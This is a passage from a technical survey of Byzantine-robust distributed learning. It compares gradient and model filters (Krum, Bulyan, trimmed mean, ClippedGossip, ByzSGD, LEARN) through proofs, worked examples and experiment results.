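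The attack's design suggests an explanation. In even rounds, the false values are mostly larger than the honest ones. The trimmed mean drops the four false values and the four lowest honest values, so the average of the other twelve is too high in every coordinate. If the honest values are normally distributed, this bias is about 0.4 of their standard deviation. The median has a similar bias. Bulyan avoids it because its Krum stage can exclude the distant false vectors before Bulyan trims each coordinate.

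Krum has more trouble in odd rounds, when the false vectors are almost zero. If the noise in the honest gradients is much longer than the true gradient, two honest gradients are about $\sqrt2$ noise lengths apart, but each is only about one noise length from zero. A near-zero vector therefore gets a good score, and if Krum picks it, the server's model hardly moves.

The methods ranked differently in the model test. Without an attack, all of them except Krum and the slow ByRDiE did almost as well as DGD. With two Byzantine nodes, DGD failed, while every filtering method did about as well as before. Krum was the weakest filter, and Bulyan was again effective. Krum's weakness even without attackers is unsurprising, since each node replaces its own model with a neighbour's and loses the effect of its earlier gradient steps unless some neighbour has adopted its model.

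Some details of the model test are uncertain. Shenouda, Yang and Bajwa (2020), in *Codebase---Adversary-resilient distributed and decentralized statistical inference and machine learning*, say that reproducing the published results requires 100 samples per node, not 2,000. They had lost the original code for Krum and Bulyan, and their new versions support the same conclusions but do not reproduce those two curves exactly. All methods used Adam, so even the BRIDGE-T run did not exactly match the algorithm in the convergence proof. The new code took about 100 seconds per run for BRIDGE and its variants, and about three days for ByRDiE.

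### BRIDGE beside the gradient filters

Yang and colleagues also ran BRIDGE-T on the image task from the gradient test, with the same division of data and the same attack. To make the network dense enough for four Byzantine nodes, they raised the probability of a link to 0.7, which gave each node about 13 neighbours on average. BRIDGE was competitive with the server methods with and without the attack, and converged faster.

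This result does not show that filtering models is better than filtering gradients. Yang and colleagues say the high connectivity may partly explain it, and they call a careful comparison an open problem. The attacks may also differ in strength, even though both settings use the same false vectors. A near-zero gradient slows training by shrinking the server's step, whereas a near-zero model pulls a node's parameters towards zero and can undo earlier training. A value of 20 may also be much easier to filter out in one setting than in the other.

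It is just as hard to rank the filters by comparing the gradient test with the model test, because the two differed in their share of Byzantine nodes, data, type of model and attack. Results in the model test also depended on which nodes could receive messages from which others. Any of these differences could explain why the median did poorly on gradients and well on models.

### Tests with fifty nodes

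The 2022 version of BRIDGE compared the variants in networks of 50 nodes, where each pair was again linked with probability one half. The table shows their accuracy with a linear classifier on handwritten digits. No node was Byzantine, but the filters allowed for one.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DGD | 87.8% |
| BRIDGE-T | 87.6% |
| BRIDGE-M | 87.3% |
| BRIDGE-K | 86.9% |
| BRIDGE-B | 83.1% |

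Here BRIDGE-B, the Bulyan variant, did worst, and BRIDGE-K, the Krum variant, did nearly as well as the other two. In the earlier model test, Bulyan had done better than Krum. Fang and colleagues think BRIDGE-T did best because it keeps information from more neighbours, but that cannot explain why BRIDGE-B did worse than BRIDGE-K, which keeps only one neighbour's model. With two or four Byzantine nodes, all four variants still learned fairly good classifiers.

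Fang and colleagues then increased the number of Byzantine nodes to as many as 24. BRIDGE-T and BRIDGE-M performed about equally well, with BRIDGE-K close behind. BRIDGE-B could not run in most of the networks because nodes had too few neighbours. At a link probability of one half, BRIDGE-T could not run with 18 or more Byzantine nodes, and only BRIDGE-M could run with 24.

In that last case, an honest node had on average about 12 Byzantine neighbours and 12 honest ones, so many honest nodes must have received more false models than honest ones. BRIDGE-M tolerated this because the attackers sent random vectors. If they had all sent the same false model, that model would have been the median wherever they formed a majority.

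Krum did worst on the hardest task, classifying small colour images with a convolutional network. With two or four Byzantine nodes, BRIDGE-K got stuck at a poor solution, while BRIDGE-T and BRIDGE-M came close to the accuracy reached by training with all the data in one place.

### Later theory

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that MultiKrum, which averages several vectors with low Krum scores, is a robust rule. It also improves the known bounds for Krum. These results concern how accurately a rule estimates the average of the honest vectors in a fixed set, not whether nodes that apply the rule repeatedly will agree. In the fully connected example with one Byzantine node, Krum's error is only about as large as the honest standard deviation, which such a bound allows, yet the two groups never agree.

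*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) divides the distance between a rule's output and the geometric median of the honest vectors by the uncertainty about where that median lies. It proves that this ratio is unbounded for Krum and MultiKrum, even if the Byzantine nodes send nothing. For example, if three honest vectors form an equilateral triangle, the geometric median is at the centre, but Krum has to return a corner. The result is less damaging than it sounds, because with no false vectors there is no uncertainty, so the denominator is zero and even a tiny error makes the ratio infinite.

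*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) identifies three obstacles to peers reproducing the result that a coordinator would get from Krum or the trimmed mean. The result depends on all the vectors together, so peers cannot compute it by combining partial results. Robust selection can also be discontinuous; a tiny change in one vector can make Krum choose a completely different one. Finally, a Byzantine node can send different vectors to different peers, so the peers need to agree on what to exclude. BRIDGE's nodes do not have to compute identical results in each round, but their differences must shrink over time, and Krum's sudden switches between models can prevent this.

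## Clipping towards a node's own model

Unlike a gradient filter's error, a parameter filter's error enters the new model at full size. Let $\bar w_j$ be the average that node $j$ would compute from honest models alone, and let $e$ be the filter's error. The update is then

$$w_j^{t+1} = \bar w_j + e - \rho\, g_j(w_j^t) = \bar w_j - \rho\Big(g_j(w_j^t) - \frac{e}{\rho}\Big).$$

An error of $e$ in the model has the same effect as an error of $e/\rho$ in the gradient. With $\rho = 0.01$, for example, a model error of length 0.02 is equivalent to a gradient error of length 2.

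The filter's error therefore has to shrink with the step size, and it does if it is proportional to the honest spread. Suppose filtering halves the spread in every round and the gradient steps add $\rho G$ to it. The spread then settles at $2\rho G$. If the filter's error is at most a fifth of the spread, it is at most $0.4\rho G$, which corresponds to a gradient error of at most $0.4G$ for any step size.

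The error also has to be well below the spread, or it can undo everything that averaging has achieved.

### ClippedGossip step by step

The ClippedGossip algorithm of He and colleagues ties the filter's error to the spread by measuring every received model from the node's own. In each round, honest node $j$ does the following:

1. It adds its new gradient to a momentum vector, as in worker momentum.
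2. It takes a step against this vector, which gives an intermediate model $u_j$.
3. It sends $u_j$ to its neighbours and receives their models $u_i$.
4. It shortens each difference $u_i - u_j$ to a maximum length $\tau_j$ and adds the weighted sum of the shortened differences to $u_j$.

The last step is

$$w_j^{t+1} = u_j + \sum_{i \in \mathcal N_j} \alpha_{ji}\,(u_i - u_j)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau_j}{\lVert u_i - u_j \rVert}\right).$$

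*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) describes this as projecting each received model onto a ball around the node's own model. Suppose a node holds 3, receives 2.6, 3.2 and a false 9, and gives each a weight of 1/4. With $\tau = 0.5$, clipping reduces the third difference from 6 to 0.5 and leaves the other two, −0.4 and 0.2, unchanged. The node moves to 3.075, instead of the 4.45 it would reach without clipping.

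The node excludes no neighbor, so even a few links to a distant group affect its model. In the eight-node example where the median and Krum left two groups at 0 and 1, ClippedGossip with weights of 1/6 and $\tau = 0.3$ moves the groups to 0.1 and 0.9 in the first round.

Two honest neighbours must give each other equal weights. They can use $1/(n + 1)$, where $n$ is the larger of their neighbour counts. A Byzantine node that understates its count still gets a weight of at most $1/(m + 1)$ from an honest neighbour, where $m$ is the honest node's count.

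### Choosing the clipping radius

The radius $\tau_j$ has to limit false models without cutting too much from honest ones. Let $\delta$ be the total weight of node $j$'s Byzantine neighbours, and let

$$V = \sum_{i \in \mathcal N_j \cap H} \alpha_{ji} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

measure how far its honest neighbours' models are from its own. The Byzantine neighbours can move the node by at most $\delta\tau_j$. Shortening an honest difference of length $x$ removes less than $x^2/\tau_j$, so clipping honest models adds an error of at most $V/\tau_j$. The sum of the two is smallest at $\tau_j = \sqrt{V/\delta}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{\delta V}$. This error goes to zero as the honest models come together.

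A fixed radius does not have this property. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, Byzantine neighbours can shift a node by 0.01 in every round, however close the honest models are. If $\rho = 0.01$, this shift is equivalent to a gradient error of 1. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) point out in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* that clipping with a constant radius cannot meet their robustness condition.

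Tests by Wu and colleagues in 2022 illustrate the risk. Ten honest nodes learned to classify handwritten digits while two Byzantine nodes sent the honest nodes' average with its sign reversed. The table compares the accuracy of three methods: clipping towards the node's own model with a fixed radius, ordinary averaging, and their iterative outlier scissor.

| Method | Evenly mixed data | One digit per node |
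|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, no protection | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Clipping, radius 0.1 (mixed) or 0.3 (one digit) | 35.7% | 49.0% |
| Iterative outlier scissor | 91.7% | 91.7% |

Clipping did much better against most of the other attacks in these tests. He and colleagues tried clipping radii from 0.1 to 10 against three different attacks and found that the choice of radius made little difference.

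### The guarantee for heterogeneous data

From here on, let $\delta$ be the largest Byzantine weight at any honest node. The spectral gap $\gamma$ measures how well the honest nodes are connected. Without an attack, one round of averaging multiplies the root-mean-square distance of the honest models from their average by at most $1 - \gamma$. The gap is 1 if every honest node averages all the honest models with equal weights, and 0 if the network of honest nodes is disconnected.

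He and colleagues prove that one round of ClippedGossip, with a suitable radius, multiplies the distance from the old honest average by at most

$$1 - \gamma + c\sqrt\delta,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The models are certain to come closer to that average only if $\gamma > c\sqrt\delta$. Better connections help the honest nodes agree, and Byzantine weight works against them.

For training, the losses must be smooth but need not be convex. As before, $s^2$ bounds the noise in one honest gradient and $\zeta^2$ bounds the differences between honest nodes' gradients. If $\delta$ is at most a constant times $\gamma^2$, the average squared gradient at the mean of the honest models falls to order

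$$\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\gamma^2} + \varepsilon$$

after a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{s^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac1M + \delta\right) + \frac{\zeta}{\gamma\,\varepsilon^{3/2}} + \frac{s^{2/3}}{\gamma^{2/3}\varepsilon^{4/3}} + \frac{1}{\gamma\,\varepsilon}.$$

The honest nodes also reach consensus, since the mean squared distance from their average falls as $\zeta^2/(\gamma^2 T)$ over $T$ rounds.

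The term $\delta\zeta^2/\gamma^2$ does not shrink with longer training. In a fully connected network it is of order $\delta\zeta^2$, the same as the unavoidable error with a central server, but it is much larger in a poorly connected network. In an example from He and colleagues, a single link joins two fully connected groups of ten nodes, giving $\gamma = 0.0154$. Adding one random link between the groups raises $\gamma$ to 0.0286, which reduces $1/\gamma^2$ from about 4,200 to 1,200.

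The theorem covers heterogeneous data and a wider class of losses than the theory of BRIDGE-T, and it does not require every reduced graph to have a source component. He and colleagues add that it holds even where Byzantine neighbours outnumber honest ones, but this is true only if the Byzantine neighbours have little weight, because the theorem requires a small $\delta$ at every honest node.

In 2022, He and colleagues trained a digit classifier without any attackers on the network of two groups. One group held the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. With the trimmed mean or the geometric median, the first group's average model reached only 50% accuracy, because the nodes discarded the few models from the other group. ClippedGossip did as well as ordinary averaging.

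Evenly mixed data did not solve the problem for a neural network trained on small colour images. With the same two filters, each group's average model exceeded 80% accuracy, but the model averaged over both groups stayed below 30%. The groups had settled at different minima of the loss. Nodes with the same data can therefore end up with very different models, even when each model is good.

### The objection from the BRIDGE authors

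Fang and colleagues object that this approach needs "clairvoyant knowledge" of the network, including which nodes are Byzantine. They also note that, even in a fully connected network, the proof holds only if the Byzantine nodes' total weight is at most $9.76 \times 10^{-5}$. If all nodes have equal weight, the network would need more than 10,000 nodes for the proof to cover a single Byzantine one.

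The first objection applies to the radius in the proof, because $V$ adds up distances to honest neighbours only. He and colleagues also give a radius that a node can compute. The node takes its nearest neighbours, up to a total weight of $1 - \delta$, and sets

$$\tau_j^2 = \sum_{i \in \mathcal S_j} \alpha_{ji} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal S_j$ is the set of these neighbours. This requires a bound on the Byzantine weight but no knowledge of who is honest. It gives a smaller radius than the theory calls for, and it worked well in their tests, but the convergence theorem does not cover it.

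He et al. give the limit on Byzantine weight only as $\delta = O(\gamma^2)$, without specifying the constant. The tiny number that Fang et al. cite comes from how the proof bounds the error, and the algorithm does not necessarily fail at that value. Gaucher et al. later obtained a much better limit for the same type of radius, though setting the radius still requires knowing which nodes are honest.

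He and colleagues object that trimmed-mean methods such as BRIDGE need dense networks with an honest majority around every node, and have only asymptotic convergence guarantees. The objection about convergence does not apply to the 2022 version of BRIDGE, which has a proven convergence rate.

### Testing models on one's own data

A node can also check how well a received model performs. UBAR, first called MOZI, combines this check with a comparison of distances. As He and colleagues describe it, a node first keeps a fixed share of the received models, those closest to its own. It then evaluates these on a random sample of its own data and keeps only those whose loss is no higher than that of its own model. If none passes, it keeps the one with the lowest loss. Finally, it averages the remaining models with its own and takes a gradient step.

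The loss check can catch a false model that lies close to the honest ones but performs worse. It can also reject honest models. For example, a node that has only the digits 0 to 4 will measure a high loss for a model trained on 5 to 9, although that model contains information the node cannot learn from its own data. In the test with two groups, UBAR stayed at 50% accuracy, like the trimmed mean.

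Fang and colleagues add that UBAR's two rounds of exclusion limit how many Byzantine nodes it can tolerate. They also call UBAR's analysis unrealistic because it assumes that false models are always outliers.

### Contraction and balanced weights

Wu and colleagues give two conditions that apply to many rules. They compare a rule's output at honest node $j$ with a weighted average $\bar w_j$ of the honest models that the node holds or receives. The rule has contraction constant $\theta$ if the distance from its output to $\bar w_j$ is at most $\theta$ times the largest distance from $\bar w_j$ to any of those models.

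Let $A$ be the matrix of the weights in these averages, with one row per honest node, and let $J$ be the matrix that gives every honest node equal weight. Consensus requires

$$\theta < \frac{p}{8\sqrt{|H|}}, \qquad p = 1 - \lVert (I - J)A \rVert^2.$$

The number $p$ is 1 in a full network with equal weights and close to 0 in a poorly connected one. Under this condition, the mean squared distance between the honest models and their average is of order $\rho^2(s^2 + \zeta^2)$. The error that the filter adds to a model therefore shrinks in proportion to $\rho$, which is the condition that the argument about scale depends on.

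The second condition is that the columns of $A$ also sum to one, which gives all honest nodes the same total influence. Consider three honest nodes in a line, each averaging equally over itself and its neighbours. Node $j$ has the loss $\frac12(w - c_j)^2$, with $c_j$ = 0, 7 and 0 along the line. The middle node has 3/7 of the influence, so small steps lead to 3 instead of the correct minimizer, 7/3. If each link has weight 1/3 and the end nodes keep 2/3 for themselves, the influence is equal and the error disappears.

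If $\chi^2$ is the mean squared deviation of the column sums from one, the lasting squared gradient is of order

$$(\theta^2 |H| + \chi^2)(s^2 + \zeta^2),$$

times a factor that grows as $\theta$ approaches its limit. Slightly unbalanced weights therefore do only slight harm. In a 2022 test where two pairs of similar rules differed mainly in this balance, the balanced rule of each pair gained about one percentage point.

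In a full network, the contraction constants of the trimmed mean, clipping and the iterative outlier scissor approach zero as the share of Byzantine nodes does, so these rules meet the first condition when that share is small enough. Krum and both medians never meet it because their constants exceed one. In an incomplete network, the trimmed mean can make the weights unbalanced, while the outlier scissor, and clipping with a suitable radius, keep them balanced.

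The limits on the number of Byzantine nodes are again very strict. For the outlier scissor, $\theta$ is at most $12u/(1 - 3u)$, where $u$ is the largest total weight that a node may discard. With equal weights in a fully connected network, the first condition then requires more than 9,000 nodes to tolerate one Byzantine node. In the 2022 experiments, the rule worked with up to six Byzantine nodes alongside 20 honest ones.

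Most of this gap comes from the factor $\sqrt{|H|}$. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) track the largest distance between an honest model and the average instead of the mean squared distance, and their consensus condition does not contain this factor. With the same bound on $\theta$, a little over 50 nodes would be enough, at least for the weaker attack they study.

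### How many Byzantine neighbours a network can bear

Gaucher and colleagues look for a limit that applies to every algorithm. Let $b$ now be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours of any honest node, and suppose every link has the same weight. The algebraic connectivity $\mu$ of the honest network is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian, the matrix with each node's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link. It equals the number of honest nodes if they are all linked to one another, and it is small if cutting a few links would split them into two large parts.

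They study updates of the form

$$w_j^{\text{new}} = w_j + \eta\, F\big(\{w_i - w_j\}_{i \in \mathcal N_j}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size for communication and $F$ is a robust substitute for the sum of the differences. The rule $F$ has constant $q$ if

$$\Big\lVert F - \sum_{i \in \mathcal N_j \cap H} (w_i - w_j) \Big\rVert^2 \le q\,b \sum_{i \in \mathcal N_j \cap H} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2.$$

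If $\eta$ is small enough, one round multiplies the models' mean squared distance from the original honest average by at most $1 - \eta(\mu - 2qb)$, so this distance must shrink if $2qb < \mu$. The factor 2 arises because each honest link contributes to the error at both ends.

No algorithm can guarantee this improvement for all networks with a given $\mu$ and $b$ if $2b \ge \mu$. To see why, suppose every node in one fully connected group holds 0, every node in another holds 1, and each node has $k$ links to the other group. Then $\mu = 2k$. If each node at 0 also has $k$ Byzantine neighbours that send −1, it receives $k$ models at 1 and $k$ at −1, and it cannot distinguish the honest ones from the Byzantine ones. Moving in either direction could take it away from the honest average. More honest neighbours in its own group do not help, because they all hold 0.

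The values of $q$ that Gaucher and colleagues prove lead to the following limits on $b$.

| Honest network | $\mu$ | Any rule ($2b < \mu$) | $q = 2$ ($4b < \mu$) | $q = 4$ ($8b < \mu$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 nodes, fully connected | 26 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Two full groups of 13, each node with 8 links to the other group | 16 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Two full groups of ten, joined by one link | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

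A node can achieve $q = 2$ by setting its clipping radius to the $2b$-th largest distance between its own model and those it has received. For example, with $b = 1$ and distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 9, the radius is 0.6. The radius from He and colleagues' proof gives $q = 4$, as does a rule that drops the $b$ models farthest from the node's own and adds up the other differences. A third choice of radius gives $q = 1$, the best possible value, but like the radius from the proof, it requires knowing which nodes are honest.

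The general condition with $\kappa$ for gradient filters also applies here, but it now limits $\kappa$. In a full network, a rule qualifies only if $\kappa$ is below about one half. The known values for Krum and both medians are at least 4, which is too high. The trimmed mean qualifies if fewer than about a fifteenth of a node's neighbours are Byzantine.

| Rule | Meets Wu and colleagues' first condition for a small Byzantine share | Keeps weights balanced in any network | Proven Byzantine share in a full network, from Gaucher and colleagues' condition |
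|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, both medians | no | no | none |
| Trimmed mean | yes | no | about 1/15 |
| Iterative outlier scissor | yes | yes | – |
| Clipping, radius from He and colleagues' proof | yes | yes | 1/9 |
| Dropping the $b$ farthest models | – | – | 1/9 |
| Clipping at the $2b$-th largest distance | – | – | 1/5 |
| Clipping, best radius if honest nodes are known | – | – | 1/3 |

With the clipping radius of He and colleagues, the limit on Byzantine nodes in a fully connected network has risen from about one in 10,000 to one in nine. No algorithm can guarantee tolerance of more than one in three based on $\mu$ and $b$. A particular network may tolerate more, since the impossibility result shows only that the algorithm fails on some network with the same $\mu$ and $b$.

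Repeating the filter brings the honest models arbitrarily close together, but their average may drift in every round. In a fully connected network of 20 honest and 2 Byzantine nodes, one round of the computable clipping rule reduces the mean squared distance from the original average to at most 40% of its initial value. After many rounds, the nodes agree on a common model, but the upper bound on its squared distance from the original average is 4.4 times that initial value.

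During training, several rounds of filtering between gradient steps can still help, though they require more communication. Let $\beta_b = 2qb/\mu$ and let $\gamma$ be the ratio of the Laplacian's smallest non-zero eigenvalue to its largest. With one round per gradient step, the lasting squared gradient is of order $\zeta^2/(\gamma^2(1 - \beta_b)^2)$. With enough rounds, this falls to order $\beta_b\zeta^2/(\gamma(1 - \beta_b))$, which is zero when there are no Byzantine nodes.

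Attackers can also exploit how the network is connected. In the dissensus attack of He and colleagues, Byzantine neighbours send a node models that lie on the opposite side of its own model from those of its honest neighbours, so plain averaging leaves its model unchanged. Gaucher and colleagues' attack is designed for a longer-term effect and pushes apart the models in the two parts of the network with the weakest connections between them.

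### Dropping links at random

Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, combine clipping with randomly interrupting suspicious links. Their nodes use gradient tracking, in which each node exchanges its model and a running estimate of the network's average gradient. The estimate lets honest nodes with different data reach the exact optimum, which they do not reach under plain DGD with a fixed step size.

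Each node clips every incoming message towards its own corresponding vector. It also gives each neighbour a trust score based on how far that neighbour's model and gradient estimate have recently been from its own. A poor score in either makes the node more likely to drop the link in the next round. The two nodes on a link use the same random draw, and each adds the weight of a dropped link to the weight it gives its own model, so the weights stay balanced.

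Clipping also preserves the average over the honest nodes when each pair of them uses the same radius and weight, because one node adds the same clipped difference that the other subtracts. This holds even when the radius is small enough to clip honest messages. ClippedGossip can lose this property because its nodes may use different radii.

If the nodes drop all Byzantine links and the average honest loss is strongly convex, the models converge geometrically to a region whose size depends on sampling noise and the step size, not on $\zeta$. This is an ideal case because the trust rule keeps every link with at least a small positive probability. The effects of any false messages that get through accumulate in the gradient estimates, so Dezhboro and colleagues make these estimates decay slightly in each round. The decay keeps the error bounded, but the models no longer reach the exact optimum,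 even without sampling noise. The guarantee also requires a limit on the Byzantine weight.

In tests on handwritten digits, this version was up to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than the trimmed mean under attacks whose messages resemble honest ones. It still converged when the trust score failed to identify the attackers, because clipping and fading limited the damage.

### When attackers only change labels

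Every rule so far must withstand nodes that may send anything. Peng and colleagues study a weaker attack, label poisoning, in which some nodes have false labels but otherwise follow the algorithm. For example, users of a social network might mark harmful posts as safe and then train on those labels.

False labels can distort a gradient only so much. Suppose each poisoned node's gradient lies within $a$ of the average honest gradient. With balanced weights, plain averaging of models preserves the mean over all $M$ nodes, so the nodes together follow the average of all $M$ gradients. If $b$ of the nodes are poisoned, that average is off by at most

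$$\frac{b}{M}\,a,$$

apart from the effect of disagreement between the models. The position of the poisoned nodes in the network does not matter. For a linear classifier on very uneven data, $a$ is of the same order as the normal differences between honest nodes.

How well a robust filter works depends on the share of poisoned nodes among each honest node's neighbours. Suppose a star network has a poisoned node at its centre and nine honest nodes around it, each with data for a different digit. Only a tenth of the nodes are poisoned, but every honest node's only neighbour is poisoned. If the honest nodes discard the central node's model, each learns only its own digit. Averaging with that model instead lets them receive information from one another, along with a limited error.

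Peng and colleagues tested ten nodes, each holding data for a single digit, with one poisoned node that replaced its label $y$ with $9 - y$. Plain averaging with balanced weights stayed accurate in both networks they tried. In one of these networks, the trimmed mean, ClippedGossip, the outlier scissor and two other filters lost much of their accuracy and did worse than plain averaging. Their theory predicts this result when data differ strongly between nodes and poisoned nodes are more common around some honest node than in the network as a whole. It also predicts this result when the honest nodes can reach one another only through poisoned ones.

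The advantage disappears as soon as one node departs from the algorithm, because plain averaging has no defence against the lazy attack.

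## Algorithms that filter both gradients and models

A trusted server only has to filter gradients, and a peer that computes its own gradient only has to filter models. An algorithm needs both filters when some machines hold the model, others compute the gradients, and machines of either kind may be Byzantine.

### Several servers, some of them Byzantine

The obvious protection against a Byzantine server is to run several copies of it. Classical methods keep the copies identical by making the servers agree on every update and its order. This would require sending models and gradients many times, and they can take up hundreds of megabytes. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the servers' models differ slightly. Its algorithm, ByzSGD, uses $M$ workers to compute gradients and $M_s$ servers to hold models. At most $b$ of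 the workers and $b_s$ of the servers are Byzantine.

The network is asynchronous, so messages can take any length of time. A server can't tell a slow worker from a silent Byzantine one, so it goes ahead once it has $M - b$ gradients. Different servers may then use different gradients, and their models drift apart even if all the servers are honest. ByzSGD filters at three points.

| Who filters | What | Rule | Protects against |
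|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker, every round | servers' models | coordinate-wise median | computing a gradient at a false model |
| Each server, every round | workers' gradients | minimum-diameter averaging | false gradients |
| Each server, every $T$ rounds | other servers' models | coordinate-wise median | honest servers drifting apart |

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) considers every way of leaving out $b$ of the received vectors. It then averages the remaining group with the smallest diameter, which is the largest distance between any two vectors in the group. In the earlier example with five vectors, MDA returns exactly the average of the honest vectors.

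This example traces one round for a model with one parameter $w$ and the loss $\frac12 w^2$, whose gradient is $w$. Servers A, B, C and D hold the parameter values 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.3, and server E is Byzantine. Three workers are honest and a fourth is Byzantine. The step size is 0.1.

1. Each worker waits for four models. The first receives 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and a false 50, and takes the median, 2.2. The other two honest workers receive the four honest models and get 2.1.
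2. The honest workers send the gradients 2.2, 2.1 and 2.1. The Byzantine worker sends −30.
3. Each server waits for three gradients and averages the closest two. A and B receive 2.2, 2.1 and −30 and use 2.15. C and D receive the three honest gradients and use 2.1. The models become 1.785, 1.885, 1.89 and 2.09.
4. If this is a round in which the servers exchange models, each takes the median of four, including its own. A receives the other three honest models and moves to about 1.89. D receives those of B and C and a false 50, and moves to 1.99.

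The gradient filter removed the −30 but left A and D 0.305 apart, slightly more than their initial distance of 0.3. Exchanging models then reduced the distance to about 0.10.

The filters also depend on one another. A worker's median lies within the range of the honest servers' models in each coordinate. If these models are close together, the honest workers compute their gradients at similar models, so the gradient filter compares similar vectors.

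### The limits and what the theorem assumes

Up to $b$ of the $M - b$ gradients that a server uses may be false. For the honest ones to form a majority, $M - b$ must be at least $2b + 1$, so ByzSGD needs $M \ge 3b + 1$ workers. It also needs $M_s \ge 3b_s + 2$ servers. The extra server ensures that the median is never the highest or lowest honest model received, unless several honest models coincide.

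As with the peers that used the median, an attacker could keep two groups of servers apart forever. Suppose two honest servers hold 0, two hold 1, and a fifth, Byzantine server sends each honest server that server's own value. A server at 0 stays there if it hears from the Byzantine server, the other server at 0 and either server at 1. With the other two possible sets of three senders, it moves to 0.5. If all four sets are equally likely, the largest distance between honest servers falls to 0.75 on average. If the attacker decided whose messages arrived first, the distance would never shrink. The proof therefore assumes that every possible combination of arrivals has some minimum probability.

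Under this assumption, the honest servers' models converge to one another as the step size goes to zero. By the theorem, the true gradient also converges to zero at every honest server if the workers draw their data from the same distribution.

This second claim is weaker than it appears. El-Mhamdi and colleagues emphasise that MDA tolerates much more noise than Krum. With 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the standard deviation of an honest gradient can be almost twice the length of the true gradient, whereas the original analysis of Krum allowed about a tenth of that length. But the theorem for the whole algorithm also assumes that the true gradient is always longer than $9(M - b)$ times a bound on the error of an honest gradient (144 times in this example), plus a term that grows with $d$. This condition cannot hold near a minimum. As with Krum, the proof supports only the conclusion that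 training reaches a region where the gradient is shorter than this threshold.

MDA also has to search through many groups of gradients, since there are 4,845 ways to leave out 4 of 20 and more than $10^{20}$ ways to leave out 20 of 100. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that communication usually takes longer than computation in such systems. Every server exchanges messages with every worker, so traffic grows with $M M_s d$. According to *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), an earlier design needed three rounds of messages per step instead of the usual two, and had to assume a bound on the distance between honest servers' models. ByzSGD adds a round only when the servers exchange models. In experiments published in 2020, its convergence overhead was about 32% compared with unprotected training.

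If messages arrive within a known time, a worker can fetch one server's model instead of several and test it in two ways. It first computes the ratio of the change in its gradient to the change in its model, and rejects the new model if this ratio is unusually large compared with earlier rounds. It then checks that the new model is close to the one it predicts from its own gradient. This version needs only $2b + 1$ workers but still $3b_s + 2$ servers.

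### Averaging agreement

*Collaborative Learning as an Agreement Problem* (2020), published in 2021 as *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, filters both gradients and models in a setting without servers, where every node computes gradients and holds a model. It assumes a stronger attacker than ByzSGD does, one that can choose which honest messages reach which nodes in time. It also allows heterogeneous data and non-convex losses.

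The algorithm, LEARN, relies on a procedure called averaging agreement. Each honest node starts with a vector $x_j$ and ends with a vector $y_j$. Let $D(x)$ be the largest distance between two honest vectors. For a chosen number $n$, the procedure must guarantee

$$\mathbb E\, D(y)^2 \le \frac{D(x)^2}{4^n}, \qquad \mathbb E\,\lVert \bar y - \bar x \rVert^2 \le C^2 D(x)^2,$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the honest averages. The first condition brings the nodes together. The second keeps them near the average they started from, which ordinary consensus does not guarantee, since the nodes could agree on a vector that a Byzantine node proposed.

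An older form of agreement requires the result to be a weighted average of the honest nodes' vectors. This takes at least $(d+2)b$ nodes, so a classifier with 7,840 parameters would need at least 7,842 nodes to tolerate one Byzantine node. Averaging agreement drops this requirement and can work with $3b + 1$ nodes in any dimension.

In LEARN, all honest nodes generate the same initial model from a shared random seed. In round $t$, each node computes its gradient, and the nodes run averaging agreement on these gradients with $n = \lceil \log_2 t \rceil$. Each node then takes a step against its agreed gradient. Finally, the nodes run averaging agreement on their new models with $n = 1$, which at least halves the typical distance between them.

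The gradients need a separate filter because the nodes' data differ. If each node followed its own gradient, it would move towards a model that suits its own data. Agreeing on gradients first makes the nodes' steps nearly equal. In round $t$, the steps still differ by up to about $1/t$ of the original distance between the gradients, and the sum of $1/t$ grows without limit, reaching about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds. Exchanging models prevents these small differences from accumulating.

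When all data come from a single distribution, a simpler version of the algorithm omits the agreement on gradients and still brings both the true gradient and the distance between models as close to zero as desired. This proof therefore uses the gradient filter to handle heterogeneous data.

### Why learning is as hard as agreeing

Averaging agreement is also necessary for learning. If each node $j$ has the loss $\lVert w - x_j \rVert^2$, the average of these losses is minimized at the average of the vectors $x_j$. An algorithm that can learn from any honest losses can therefore also solve averaging agreement, with practically the same constant $C$, so every impossibility result for averaging agreement applies to learning. For example, no algorithm can succeed in an asynchronous network with $3b$ nodes or fewer.

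The constant $C$ matters because the gradient that remains after training is at most about $C$ times the largest difference between honest gradients. LEARN can reach agreement by repeating either MDA, which needs at least $6b + 1$ nodes, or the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which needs only $3b + 1$. The trimmed-mean version uses a broadcast method that prevents a Byzantine node from sending different vectors to different nodes, and it ensures that any two honest nodes have at least $M - b$ received vectors in common. The table compares the constants with the smallest possible value when each node waits for $M - b$ vectors.

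| Nodes | Byzantine | MDA | Trimmed mean, $4b/\sqrt{M-b}$ | Smallest possible, $2b/(M-b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 4 | – | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 400 | – | 40 | 0.5 |

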